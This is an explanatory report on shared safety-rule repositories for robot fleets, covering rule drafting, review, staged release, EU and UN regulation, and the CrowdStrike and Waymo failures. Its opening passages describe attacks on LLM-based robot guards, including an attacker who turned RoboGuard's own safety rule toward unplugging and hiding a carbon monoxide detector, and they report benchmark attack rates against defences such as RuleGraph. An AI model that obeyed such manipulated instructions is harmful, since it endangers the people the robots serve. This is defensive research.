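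Taheri and colleagues describe a related failure in RoboGuard, an earlier system that turns safety rules into formal logic for a scene. An attacker wanted a robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it in a closet. RoboGuard's model wrote a rule against switching the detector off, but not against moving it. It also required the detector to end up on the closet shelf, so the attacker's aim became a safety rule.

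The previous section recommended including the robot's planned action in any request for a new rule. This is compatible with RuleGraph's approach as long as the request leaves out the user's words. For example, "The robot was about to push the cylinder" shows the rule's author what the rule has to govern without including the visitor's reason for the push.

RuleGraph keeps the instruction from the model only while the model writes rules. The model then reads the instruction and selects the relevant rules. It also splits the instruction into parts, decides which parts are legitimate, and drops any rule that would make a legitimate part impossible. If the model believed the visitor's story at this stage, it could drop a sound rule about the cylinder, and the robot would push the cylinder even though the repository's copy of the rule was unchanged.

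The system then makes a separate plan for each remaining rule and has the model judge whether the plan obeys it. The judge does not receive the planner's reasons, so a clever justification cannot make it accept a bad plan. RuleGraph combines the plans two at a time until one plan satisfies every rule. With eight rules, the whole process can take 15 rounds of planning, each with up to seven attempts and seven judgements, or up to 210 calls to a language model. That is too slow for a robot that must move away from a leak immediately.

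Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph on 70 attacks from RoboGuard's benchmark and on 97 longer instructions they wrote themselves, most of which mix one dangerous task with harmless ones. The table gives the main results, all from systems using GPT-4o. A system succeeded if it refused the dangerous part and correctly planned everything else. SafePlan, another earlier system, screens instructions and then checks the plan.

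| System | Attacks that worked, 70 attacks (%) | Successes, 70 attacks (%) | Attacks that worked, 97 longer instructions (%) | Successes, 97 longer instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.6 | 1.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| One plan with a judge | 4.3 | 87.1 | 14.4 | 18.6 |
| RoboGuard | 5.7 | 82.9 | 9.3 | 16.5 |
| SafePlan | 2.9 | 94.3 | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| RuleGraph | 0.0 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 83.5 |

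RuleGraph also planned all 40 harmless instructions correctly, so it did not block attacks simply by refusing everything. It blocked every attack even when the attacker could read its internal decisions and try again. When the team repeated the 70 attacks with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, RuleGraph again blocked them all, while each of the other protective systems let some through. However, no failures in 97 instructions is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

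The system's lead on the longer instructions comes mainly from completing the harmless tasks, which the other systems usually refused along with the dangerous one or failed to plan correctly. Taheri and colleagues did not test a version in which the model sees the instruction while writing the rules, so it is unclear how much withholding it contributed. They did test the planning method, and when a single plan had to satisfy all the rules at once, successes fell to 67.0% and two attacks worked.

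Like Sima and colleagues' kitchen robot, RuleGraph received a correct list of objects, so these tests don't show how it would handle a mislabelled cylinder.

### Newer models and tests

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo are now several generations old. The *Gemini Robotics* (2025) report found that constitutions also improved the safety answers of Google's next models and offset some of the damage from the inverted prompt. Current models are much stronger, so they should write better rules. But they should also judge situations better without rules, so a constitution would improve their answers less in normal mode.

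Google DeepMind has since changed what its benchmark measures. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can estimate the risk of injury, follow the limits of a particular robot body, and recognize danger in video. One question asks for the last moment when someone could have prevented an accident. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, the tests showed that models understand danger better in text than in video, reason poorly about the limits of a specific body, and do worse if they are small enough to run on the robot.

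If small onboard models contain less knowledge about danger, they would benefit most from a repository of rules that a larger model wrote in advance. If models reason poorly about a robot's own limits, engineers, not the model, should supply the numbers in a rule, such as braking distances and maximum loads.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. A robot also needs to ask for help when it is missing a rule. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model, Google's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby.

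The announcement gives no scores for these abilities. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports "significant gains" without figures and refers readers to a separate safety report. The newer benchmarks test how well models recognize danger and follow rules, not how well they write rules. The 84.3% from March 2025 therefore still appears to be the best published score for robot constitutions written by a model, and it can't be compared directly with results on the later versions.

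*ARC* adds that a model's score on ASIMOV-Agentic does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A hospital, for example, would still have to decide whether its robots may carry full cylinders, which no general benchmark can answer. It would also need to choose its model carefully, because Google DeepMind's terms for ER 2 prohibit safety-critical uses and give healthcare as an example. Those terms rule out relying on ER 2 to keep a delivery robot away from a leak and might also rule out using it to draft the cylinder rule.

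## How is a new rule checked before other robots use it?

The cylinder rule stays a candidate until the rule owner has checked it, no matter who drafts it. The owner can compare it with the stored rules, try it in simulation, have a person review it, test it on the type of robot that will use it, release it to a few robots first, and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Each check misses faults that another would catch. The first draft of the cylinder rule is a useful test case because its words "lying on the floor or hissing" also covered patients' oxygen in normal use.

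### Comparing the rule with the stored ones

Rules conflict if a robot can get into a situation where they all apply and no action satisfies them all. If engineers have written the rules' conditions in a formal language, a program can search for such a situation before other robots receive the new rule.

The search for conflicts has to cover larger groups of rules as well as pairs. In the earlier case, the robot was in a fire doorway with a leak ahead. If a third rule bans reversing towards a bed and there is a bed behind the robot, it can obey any two of the three bans but not all three. In a repository of 500 rules, a candidate forms 500 pairs with the stored rules and 124,750 groups of three. Nobody can read through that many, but a solver, a program that looks for a combination of facts meeting a list of conditions, can search directly for a situation in which the robot can't obey every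 rule. If the rules exist only as sentences, a language model has to compare them, and it will miss some conflicts.

This check finds only contradictions between rules, so it can miss a mistaken rule. The draft cylinder rule is mistaken but doesn't contradict any other ban. The check would reveal the fault only if the repository also contained a duty, such as bringing medicines to the bedside, because a robot would then have to break one of the two rules when a patient's oxygen was hissing.

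### Simulation and old records

In a simulation, engineers can put a fallen cylinder into a copy of the corridor and see what the robots do. This reveals faults that appear only when robots are moving or when there are several of them. For example, the first robot might stop at a sensible distance, but five more might queue behind it until no bed can get through. However, a simulation contains only what its engineers put in, so the draft rule passes if the simulated oxygen supply makes no sound.

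Records from real robots can fill part of this gap. The owner can check the candidate rule's condition against every situation description the fleet sent in the past month and count the matches. A rule about leaking cylinders should match a few times at most. If it matches 4,000 times, mostly at bedsides, the owner can see that it is faulty before any robot obeys it. The count leaves out anything the robots didn't record, so it wouldn't help with a rule that depends on sound if the fleet has no microphones.

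### Human review

A nurse would probably notice the word "or" at once, because nurses know oxygen equipment hisses. People can also judge whether a rule is worth the disruption it causes.

A reviewer who has just seen a picture of a leaking cylinder on the floor will tend to read the draft rule with that picture in mind, and may approve it. Reviewers can judge a rule better from a list of the past situations it would have matched than from its text alone. Review is also slow, and a reviewer can't tell from the rule's text whether a particular robot can brake in time, because that depends on the robot's body.

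### Letting the receiving robot decide

*Silicon Language* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a design for sharing knowledge between different types of robot, leaves the decisive test to the robot that receives the new material. Liu, Meng and colleagues argue that engineers now have to adapt and recheck every skill for each new type of robot, so their workload grows with the fleet. The researchers want each robot to publish what it has learned and judge for itself what to take from others.

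Robots in this design exchange "knowledge packets" through a central hub. A packet's header lists the robot that produced it, its version, the conditions in which it applies, what it depends on and who may use it. The body holds the knowledge, such as a trained network, a map or a description of a program. The metadata records where and on what hardware the robot learned it, and how it performed. Most packets contain skills rather than behavioural rules, but a packet can carry safety rules along with a skill.

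The receiving robot evaluates a packet in four steps:

1. It compares the packet's conditions, environment and hardware with its own, and rejects obvious mismatches.
2. It translates the content for its own sensors and motors.
3. It tries the result in simulation and, if that goes well, in a limited trial in the real world. It records changes in task completion, efficiency, safety and use of resources, and compares them with pass marks set beforehand.
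4. It labels the packet usable, partly usable or unusable, and reports a negative verdict to the hub.

A packet that fails its safety criteria is unusable, however much time it saves. Judging safety separately is better than combining it with the other measures, because in a single total a large gain in speed could offset a few more near misses.

The label "partly usable" suits skills better than rules. The robot keeps only the fragments it has verified, which is sensible for a program with nine stages, but dropping part of a rule can leave the robot following a different rule. For example, it might keep the ban on touching hissing cylinders but drop the exception for patients' oxygen.

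A robot adopts a packet gradually. For numerical settings, it can blend the new values with the old, increasing the share of the new step by step. A ban can't be partly applied, so for rules and anything similar Liu and colleagues propose three stages. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", in which the robot works out what it would do but doesn't act on it. The new version then controls the robot in limited circumstances, and finally in all circumstances. If performance falls below a set level, the robot restores the previous version.

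### A score that works against prohibitions

The hub collects the robots' reviews and calculates a fitness score for each packet:

F = (1/n) × Σ (w₁C + w₂E + w₃R)

The sum runs over the n robots that have reviewed the packet. C, E and R are the changes each robot measured in task completion, efficiency and resource use, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean improvement. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1.

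Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One robot reports changes of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, for a weighted sum of 0.24. Another reports 0, 0.1 and −0.2, for a weighted sum of −0.01. The packet's fitness is the average of the two, 0.115. The hub recommends high-scoring packets and marks low-scoring ones for improvement or removal. It labels packets without reviews "unscored" so that they aren't mistaken for poor ones.

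This formula would penalize a good prohibition, because safety counts only as a gate and a rule earns no credit for the harm it prevents. The cylinder rule, for example, prevents fires but makes robots abandon or delay deliveries. A robot that followed it might report −0.1 for completion, −0.2 for efficiency and 0 for resources, which the formula combines into −0.11. The hub could therefore retire the rule even though it works as intended.

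A packet's positive score also falls over time if no robot retrieves it or reviews it favourably. This removes obsolete skills, but a rule about a rare danger may go unused for years and still be correct, so a repository that used this design would have to keep its prohibitions out of the ranking.

### Copying the rule and recomputing the number

*Silicon Language* separates safety rules from safety parameters, which is its most useful idea for a mixed fleet. Rules, such as "an emergency stop overrides every other command", pass from robot to robot unchanged, while the receiving robot recalculates parameters, such as top speed and stopping distance, for its own body.

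Stopping distance shows why this is necessary. It follows from the braking formula for the 50 cm rule, without the 50 cm margin:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Liu and colleagues used two robots. Di-Ting, an inspection robot, weighs 200 kg and moves at up to 1 metre per second. Taurus, a transport robot, weighs 500 kg and can go much faster. The team lists maximum accelerations of 0.5 and 1 metre per second squared but no braking rates, so we assume that each robot brakes as hard as it accelerates and takes half a second to react.

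At 1 metre per second, Di-Ting needs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres to stop. At 5 metres per second, Taurus needs 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 metres. If Taurus used Di-Ting's distance, it would hit the obstacle before it began to brake. Di-Ting would hardly move in a building with people in it if it used Taurus's distance.

The actual packet for Taurus sets a stopping distance of only 5 metres. This can work because the packet also slows the robot as it nears the vehicle it is following, from 6 metres per second at a gap of 12 metres to 1.6 metres per second at a gap of 5 metres. At that speed, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 2 metres.

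The design also requires each recomputed number to be at least as cautious as the sender's, but the resulting distance can still be longer than necessary or too short. If Taurus sends the rule, Di-Ting has to keep 5 metres away although 1.5 would be enough. Taurus could recompute a rule from Di-Ting as 2 metres, which would meet the requirement but be far too short, so its safety still depends on its software calculating the distance correctly.

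It is also easy to leave a number inside a rule. One of the rules the team copied unchanged makes a robot stop after losing sight of its target for 3 seconds. If they kept their speed during that time, Di-Ting would travel 3 metres, and Taurus would travel nearly 17 metres at the packet's limit of 5.56 metres per second. A repository should store every number in a rule as a separate field, so that somebody has to decide whether the number may be copied.

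### What the two robots did

The trial lasted 30 days at a laboratory in Yulin, China, that imitates the darkness, dust and narrow passages of a coal mine. Di-Ting shared a program for following a person, and Taurus shared one for following a vehicle through dust. Each robot translated the program it received. Operators copied the files between the robots by hand because the network protocol for exchanging packets was not yet running.

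Di-Ting also contributed a warning, which comes closest to a behavioural rule. On a downhill slope, its software misjudged the angle of the ground and filtered out the lower part of the person it was following. What remained no longer looked like a person, so the robot lost its target and stopped. The team stored this as a packet with a warning to other robots not to copy the ground-filtering setting unchanged on slopes steeper than about 8 degrees.

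There is very little evidence for the receiver's check. Di-Ting completed the pre-screening and translation of the vehicle-following packet and ran a preliminary real-world trial, but its detailed logs were not available, so Liu and colleagues report no verdict. No robot restored an earlier version after adopting a packet, and the hub never combined scores from several reviewers.

The published measurements come from Taurus, the robot that produced the packet. It travelled 772 metres in four recorded runs on a sand road and a factory floor. The team used these sites because neither robot had managed to follow a vehicle stably with this program in the simulated mine. In one run, Taurus lost the vehicle and a person had to step in. The team did not label the other three runs as successes or failures, or record how often the robot came too close.

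The recordings also suggest how a wrong number can go unnoticed. The packet limits Taurus to 5.56 metres per second, but the team had configured the behaviour for 5.0, and the robot reached 5.58. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the speed readings on a downhill stretch. Comparing the packet with the robot's configuration would have shown that the two limits differed.

According to the project's records, adapting a skill took hours instead of days, but the older figures include writing the skill from scratch, so the team does not claim a speed-up. *Silicon Language* presents a careful design for checking rules on the receiving robot, but no experiment has yet shown that the check would reject a bad rule.

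### How many uses a trial needs

After these checks, the owner can begin a staged release, for example with 100 robots out of 10,000. If a rule causes harm with probability p each time a robot uses it, the chance that n uses reveal the fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the rule causes harm once in 1,000 uses. A trial of 200 uses has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of revealing the fault. In the other 82% of cases, the owner sees no incident and releases a dangerous rule to everyone. A 95% chance of seeing the fault requires about 3,000 uses. The number of uses needed for that 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the probability of harm, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses requires about 30,000.

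How long this takes depends on how common the situation is. If 100 robots each use a rule about doors 50 times a day, they reach 3,000 uses within the first day. If they each meet a leaking cylinder once a year, they need 30 years. Staged release therefore tests everyday rules well but is nearly useless for rules about rare dangers, which have to be checked by simulation and review.

The calculation also assumes that staff notice and report every harmful case. If they report only half, the trial needs about 6,000 uses. Another assumption is that the trial robots meet the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. If all 100 work in a hospital whose oxygen equipment is silent, no number of uses will reveal the fault in the draft cylinder rule. The first robots should therefore be spread over several sites and include every body type in the fleet.

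Even a trial too short to reveal a fault limits the damage, because fewer robots use the rule. If each robot used the faulty rule once a day, 10,000 robots would cause about ten harmful cases a day, while 100 would cause one every ten days.

### When the rule arrives in the middle of a task

A new rule can reach a robot while the robot is carrying out a plan that the old rules allowed. Suppose the cylinder rule arrives when the corridor robot is already level with the cylinder. If the robot applies "do not drive past it" at once, it stops next to the leak. The robot has to detect the rule change, check the rest of its plan and find a safe way to continue.

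*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that measured whether robot planners can do this. It ran 125 scenarios in simulated homes. In the 25 about upgrades, the version of one of the robot's abilities changed during a task, and sometimes the robot's permissions changed too. The benchmark compared four planners. The first chooses whichever action looks most feasible, the second chooses actions only to finish the task, and the third writes program code to combine actions. The fourth is the second planner with an added filter that checks permissions and versions and keeps a log.

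| Planner | Upgrades noticed (%) | Permission violations after the upgrade (%) | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most feasible action | 68 | 28 | 0 | 100 |
| Task only | 40 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Code-writing | 40 | 47 | 0 | 100 |
| Task planner with filter | 100 | 0 | 0.32 | 80 |

The three planners without a filter often did things that the upgrade had forbidden, but they completed every task, so a test that measured only completion would have ranked them best. The filter noticed every upgrade, but it contains a version checker built for that purpose. Its adaptation score is more informative, because it shows that even a planner that knew about every change was poor at reworking its plan to fit the new permissions.

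A rule repository should avoid changing a robot's rules in the middle of a task where possible. The robot could take up most new rules between deliveries. An urgent ban can't wait, so its author should specify what a robot does if it is already breaking the ban when the rule arrives.

The 25 recovery scenarios are much less useful. Qin and colleagues injected faults such as a failed grasp or a blocked path and scored whether the robot kept the problem contained and called for help when it should. All four planners got full marks on both measures, although they completed only 44% to 48% of the tasks. The team concludes that the scenarios were too easy on these measures, since blind retrying, for example, rarely broke a rule.

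Across all five types of test, the planner with the filter scored 0.94 out of 1 for staying within its rules and under human control, while the others scored 0.58 to 0.72. But it completed fewer tasks, 70% compared with 88% to 90% for the others. The team wrote the permissions used as the correct answers, and two of the planners are simplified imitations of published systems. Nobody has yet tested whether a high score predicts fewer incidents with real robots.

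### Withdrawing a rule

Withdrawing a rule deals with faults that every earlier check missed. This works best if the owner decides in advance what will trigger a withdrawal, such as a certain number of unexplained stops in a day, because people are reluctant to give up a rule they have just approved.

Restoring the old version undoes the change in the software but, as Liu and colleagues point out, not the physical results of a trial. It also brings back the old gap, so robots will drive past leaking cylinders again if the owner withdraws the faulty cylinder rule without replacing it. A better course is to replace the rule with a placeholder that applies the default behaviour to cylinders on the floor until someone has corrected the text.

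Other rules may also depend on the withdrawn one. For example, an exception that allows robots to carry empty cylinders "despite the ban on touching cylinders" no longer makes sense if the ban is withdrawn. Removing a rule therefore requires the same comparison with the stored rules as adding one.

### When a new rule makes someone a manufacturer

European law regulates changes to machines after their sale, and a new rule in a repository could count as such a change. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

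Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, whether physical or digital, takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and must assess the machine's conformity again. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes new protection necessary. This protection is either barriers or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough.

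The cylinder rule would probably not qualify, because it makes robots more cautious and requires no new equipment. A rule that allowed medicine robots to carry full gas cylinders might qualify if the manufacturer had never planned for such loads and the robots needed a wider base to stay upright. The rule owner could then legally become the robots' manufacturer by publishing the rule.

A manufacturer can avoid this by planning for the repository from the start. The adopted version of the law, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), states in its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its head) that the risk assessment before sale should then cover foreseen software updates. Although future rules can't be assessed before they exist, the manufacturer can assess limits that all of them must stay within, such as a limit that lets shared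 rules lower a robot's top speed but never raise it.

### Machines that change their own rules

The Machinery Regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which keep learning after they are sold. These machines must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. They must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and this data must be kept for a year.

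One requirement for control systems prohibits the machine or its operators from changing "settings or rules" where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This clearly covers a robot that writes itself an exception to a safety limit. It is less clear whether it covers a rule from a remote repository, since neither the robot nor a person beside it wrote the rule. But a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that such rules are exempt, because the definition of an operator includes anyone who adjusts the machine and, under a separate requirement, a connection to a remote device must not create a hazard.

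The regulation requires records that a repository would need anyway. A machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and must collect evidence of changes to it. A log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must cover five years. For guards that enforce shared rules, this log would show which version of a rule a robot had on the day of an accident.

According to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, a third party must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A guard that only carries out rules written elsewhere might fall outside this category, even if a language model wrote the rules.

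The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify digital law, took effect on 27 July 2026. Under it, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission now has to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow technical standards developed under the AI Act.

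In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person and keeps no record that could explain why. They are right that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will contain. But *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that the deadline matches the date the AI Act's own high-risk rules take effect, so there will be a gap between the two only if the Commission is late. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions also covers part of the forklift case, at least for machines that continue to learn.

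### Updates to road vehicles

Road vehicles have had a law on software updates for longer. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), entered into force on 22 January 2021. According to GSO (2024), the standards body of the Gulf states, it covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and tractors that permit software updates. It does not cover a hospital delivery robot, but it would normally cover a driverless taxi that received new driving rules by software update.

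The regulation covers the manufacturer's process as well as the product. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates before it can get a vehicle type approved. It then has to assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension, as the software company itemis explains. This applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

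A vehicle manufacturer gives the software behind each approved function, such as steering, an identification number. The testing company UL describes how an inspector can read this number from the vehicle and check whether the function is still approved. A repository could likewise number each approved set of rules. If every robot could display that number, a hospital technician could quickly see whether a robot had the corrected cylinder rule or the draft.

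The requirements are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records one proposal and notes that manufacturers may have to change their update systems to meet a new series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists further proposals and questions about the identification numbers up to April 2026.

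## What happens when the repository fails or holds a wrong rule?

A shared rule repository can fail in four ways. It can hold a wrong rule, such as the draft cylinder rule that stops robots beside patients on oxygen. A robot can keep using an outdated copy after the owner has corrected the original. The repository, or the staff who answer its requests, can be overloaded or out of reach. The organization that runs the repository can shut it down permanently.

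Some of the remedies conflict. Fast updates replace a wrong rule sooner, but they also spread one sooner. A copy of the rules on each robot keeps the fleet working through an outage, but the copy can go out of date.

### A hundred wrong robots, or none, or all

Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1% chance of holding a wrong rule about gas cylinders. If a separate team wrote the rule for each robot, and the teams made their mistakes independently, about 100 robots would have a wrong one. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually strays from the average, would be

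√(n p (1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

where n is the number of robots and p is the chance of an error. The number of wrong robots would therefore nearly always lie between 70 and 130. If all the robots take one rule from a repository, the average is still 100, but 100 never happens. Either every robot has a correct rule or all 10,000 have a wrong one. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many machines fail in the same way at the same time.

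| | 10,000 separate rules | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots with a wrong rule | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | about 10 | about 995 |
| Chance that every robot has a correct rule | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that every robot has a wrong rule | practically zero | 1% |

The harm differs even though the averages are equal. If 100 robots stop, porters can carry the medicines, but there are not enough porters to replace 10,000 robots. The Next Web (2026) makes the same point about driverless taxis, where a fault across a fleet creates dozens or hundreds of hazards at once, whereas a driver who falls ill creates one.

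If a repository holds 500 rules, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The owner of a large repository should therefore assume that it contains a wrong rule.

Separate rule sets are also less independent than they look. Hospitals that all asked the same language model to write their rules would share some of its mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two robots' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for robots that always err together, the standard deviation becomes

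√(n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1) ρ))

With ρ at only 0.01, it rises from 10 to 100. Some common-mode failures don't involve rules. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that driverless taxis from the American company Waymo sat in gridlocked holiday traffic in San Francisco in July 2026 until their batteries ran flat.

### Exposure before withdrawal

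A wrong rule does harm only when a robot uses it, so the damage depends on how soon the owner withdraws it:

uses = robots × encounters per robot per day × days until withdrawal

If each of the fleet's 10,000 robots passes hissing oxygen equipment twice a day and the faulty cylinder rule takes six hours (0.25 days) to withdraw, the fleet applies it 10,000 × 2 × 0.25 = 5,000 times. In the same six hours, the fleet would apply a rule about doors, which a robot might use 50 times a day, 125,000 times.

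However, one correction to a shared rule fixes the whole fleet. The shared rule is wrong only 1% of the time, so the average number of bad uses is 1% of 5,000, or 50. With separate rules, about 100 robots have a wrong rule at any time. If technicians also fixed each of them within six hours, the average would again be 50, but they would have to find a different fault in each robot. If that took 30 days, there would be about 6,000 bad uses, more than the 5,000 in the shared fleet when its rule is wrong.

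Sharing a rule also makes its faults easier to notice. If the faulty rule causes harm once in 1,000 uses, as in the earlier trial example, the fleet's 20,000 daily uses produce about 20 harmful cases a day, enough for someone to see a pattern. A single robot with its own wrong rule would cause harm about once in 500 days, and staff would probably think it was bad luck.

So a shared repository can do less harm on average than separate rules, but it carries a small chance of very great harm all at once. That risk is worth taking only if a wrong rule can be withdrawn quickly. Withdrawal includes noticing the fault, tracing it to a rule, deciding to act, publishing the change and getting it onto the robots, and any of these steps can take much longer than six hours.

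### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The best-documented failure of a shared rule store comes from computer security. CrowdStrike's Falcon program downloads rules from the company's cloud for recognizing attacks, and an interpreter on each customer's computer applies them. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to these rules for Windows computers. It reverted the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update put more than 8 million Windows systems into a cycle of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

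CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a missing value. A type of rule introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but Falcon gave the interpreter only 20 values to compare with them. The tests did not reveal this because they left the 21st field as a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the interpreter never tried to read the missing value. Four rule updates of this type in March and April also used a wildcard there and worked normally. One of the two rules released in July required a particular value in the 21st field, so the interpreter tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A validation program had approved the rule because it was also written for 21 values.

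Robots could fail in the same way. Suppose each rule has fields for an object, its position and its sound, but one type of robot has no microphone and supplies only the first two. Rules that accept any sound work on that robot, but the first rule to specify "hissing" crashes the robot's guard, perhaps after months without trouble. The robot then stops if its motors need a continuing signal from the guard, but carries on without a guard if they run until the guard sends a stop signal.

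Withdrawing the rule did not repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows to be back online. A computer that keeps restarting can't reliably download a correction, and a robot whose software crashes on start-up would have the same problem. The robot should therefore keep the last working version of its rules in its own memory, so that it can return to that version without the network after, say, two failed starts.

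Before the crash, CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered the cloud rules, which the company treated as configuration data rather than code. After the crash, it began releasing rules in stages too and let customers decide when and where to install them. If every machine uses a new rule within seconds, no person can withdraw it fast enough, so staged release is the only one of these measures that does much to limit the damage.

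That system closely resembles a rule repository, with one owner, a central store, rules as data and an interpreter on every machine. The main difference is that the July rule was faulty in form and made computers crash, which nobody could overlook. A badly worded cylinder rule would instead tell robots to do the wrong thing. They would keep running and could receive a correction, but it might take days for anyone to recognize the fault.

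### Waymo's school buses

In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, but in autumn 2025 some set off again while children might still have been crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, attributes this to software features meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and then move it to clear the road.

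Both behaviours had been in the software before. The trouble began with an August 20 release that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new predictions made the software more likely to classify a car as blocking the bus. Comparing the new release's rules with the old ones would have shown no difference, since only the test for when a rule applied had changed. A repository's owner would therefore need to recheck rules after changes to the robots' perception and prediction software, even if nobody has edited a rule.

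The dates in the filing give an unusually clear record of a withdrawal:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has the faulty release |
| September 22 | First known case, found by Waymo's monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause during a study of rising numbers of such cases |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides on a correction outside the normal release schedule |
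| November 5 to 17 | The correction reaches all 3,067 vehicles in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a formal recall |

The withdrawal took 56 days, from the first known case to the last corrected car. More than five weeks passed before Waymo decided to issue a correction. The release took 12 days because Waymo sent the correction out in stages, which guards against a faulty correction but leaves some cars with the old fault for longer. There were no collisions, but police issued 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on November 14, during the release.

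The Waymo case is only partly comparable, because the cars carry their rules in their driving software instead of looking them up in a repository. But it shows how a fleet behaves when every car has the same conflict between two reasonable rules. In June 2026, Waymo had to recall nearly 4,000 robotaxis over another shared fault, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

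In a later school bus case, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives this account, which is preliminary. The mistake affected one car at one bus. If the fleet had stored the answer and reused it for similar-looking buses, one person's mistake would have caused a common-mode failure, with many cars making the same error.

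### Local copies and expiry dates

A robot that keeps a copy of the rules can look them up when the network is down. The simplest arrangement is to fetch the current version every few minutes and use the copy in between. But if the owner corrects the cylinder rule while a robot is in a basement without a signal, the robot keeps using the uncorrected draft.

An expiry time on each copy limits this. Suppose robots fetch the rules every ten minutes and each copy is valid for 24 hours. A connected robot follows a withdrawn rule for at most ten more minutes, and a disconnected one for at most 24 hours. If 100 of the 10,000 robots were out of contact for all 24 hours, they would add 200 uses to the 5,000 calculated earlier. An expiry time of one hour would cut those 200 to about 8, but any outage longer than an hour would leave the fleet without valid rules.

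Expiry can cause a common-mode failure. Every connected robot will have fetched its copy in the ten minutes before the repository goes down, so all the copies expire within ten minutes of one another a day later. Unless the owner has planned for this, thousands of robots then switch to their default behaviour at almost the same time.

One workaround is to treat permissions and prohibitions differently. An outdated prohibition usually wastes time, as when a robot avoids a corridor that has reopened. An outdated permission can be dangerous, as when a robot carries cylinders into a lift that engineers have since found too weak for them. Permissions could therefore expire after a day, leaving the underlying ban in force, while general bans stay until the owner withdraws them. Temporary bans, such as "corridor B is closed until six", should have their own end time. A disconnected robot would still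 obey a ban that is wrong, like the draft cylinder rule.

Robots can also treat new rules and withdrawals differently. Computers that were offline during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its faulty update did not crash, so a short delay before adopting a new rule gives some protection. Delaying a withdrawal gives no protection, so a robot might wait several hours before adopting a routine new permission but act on a withdrawal immediately.

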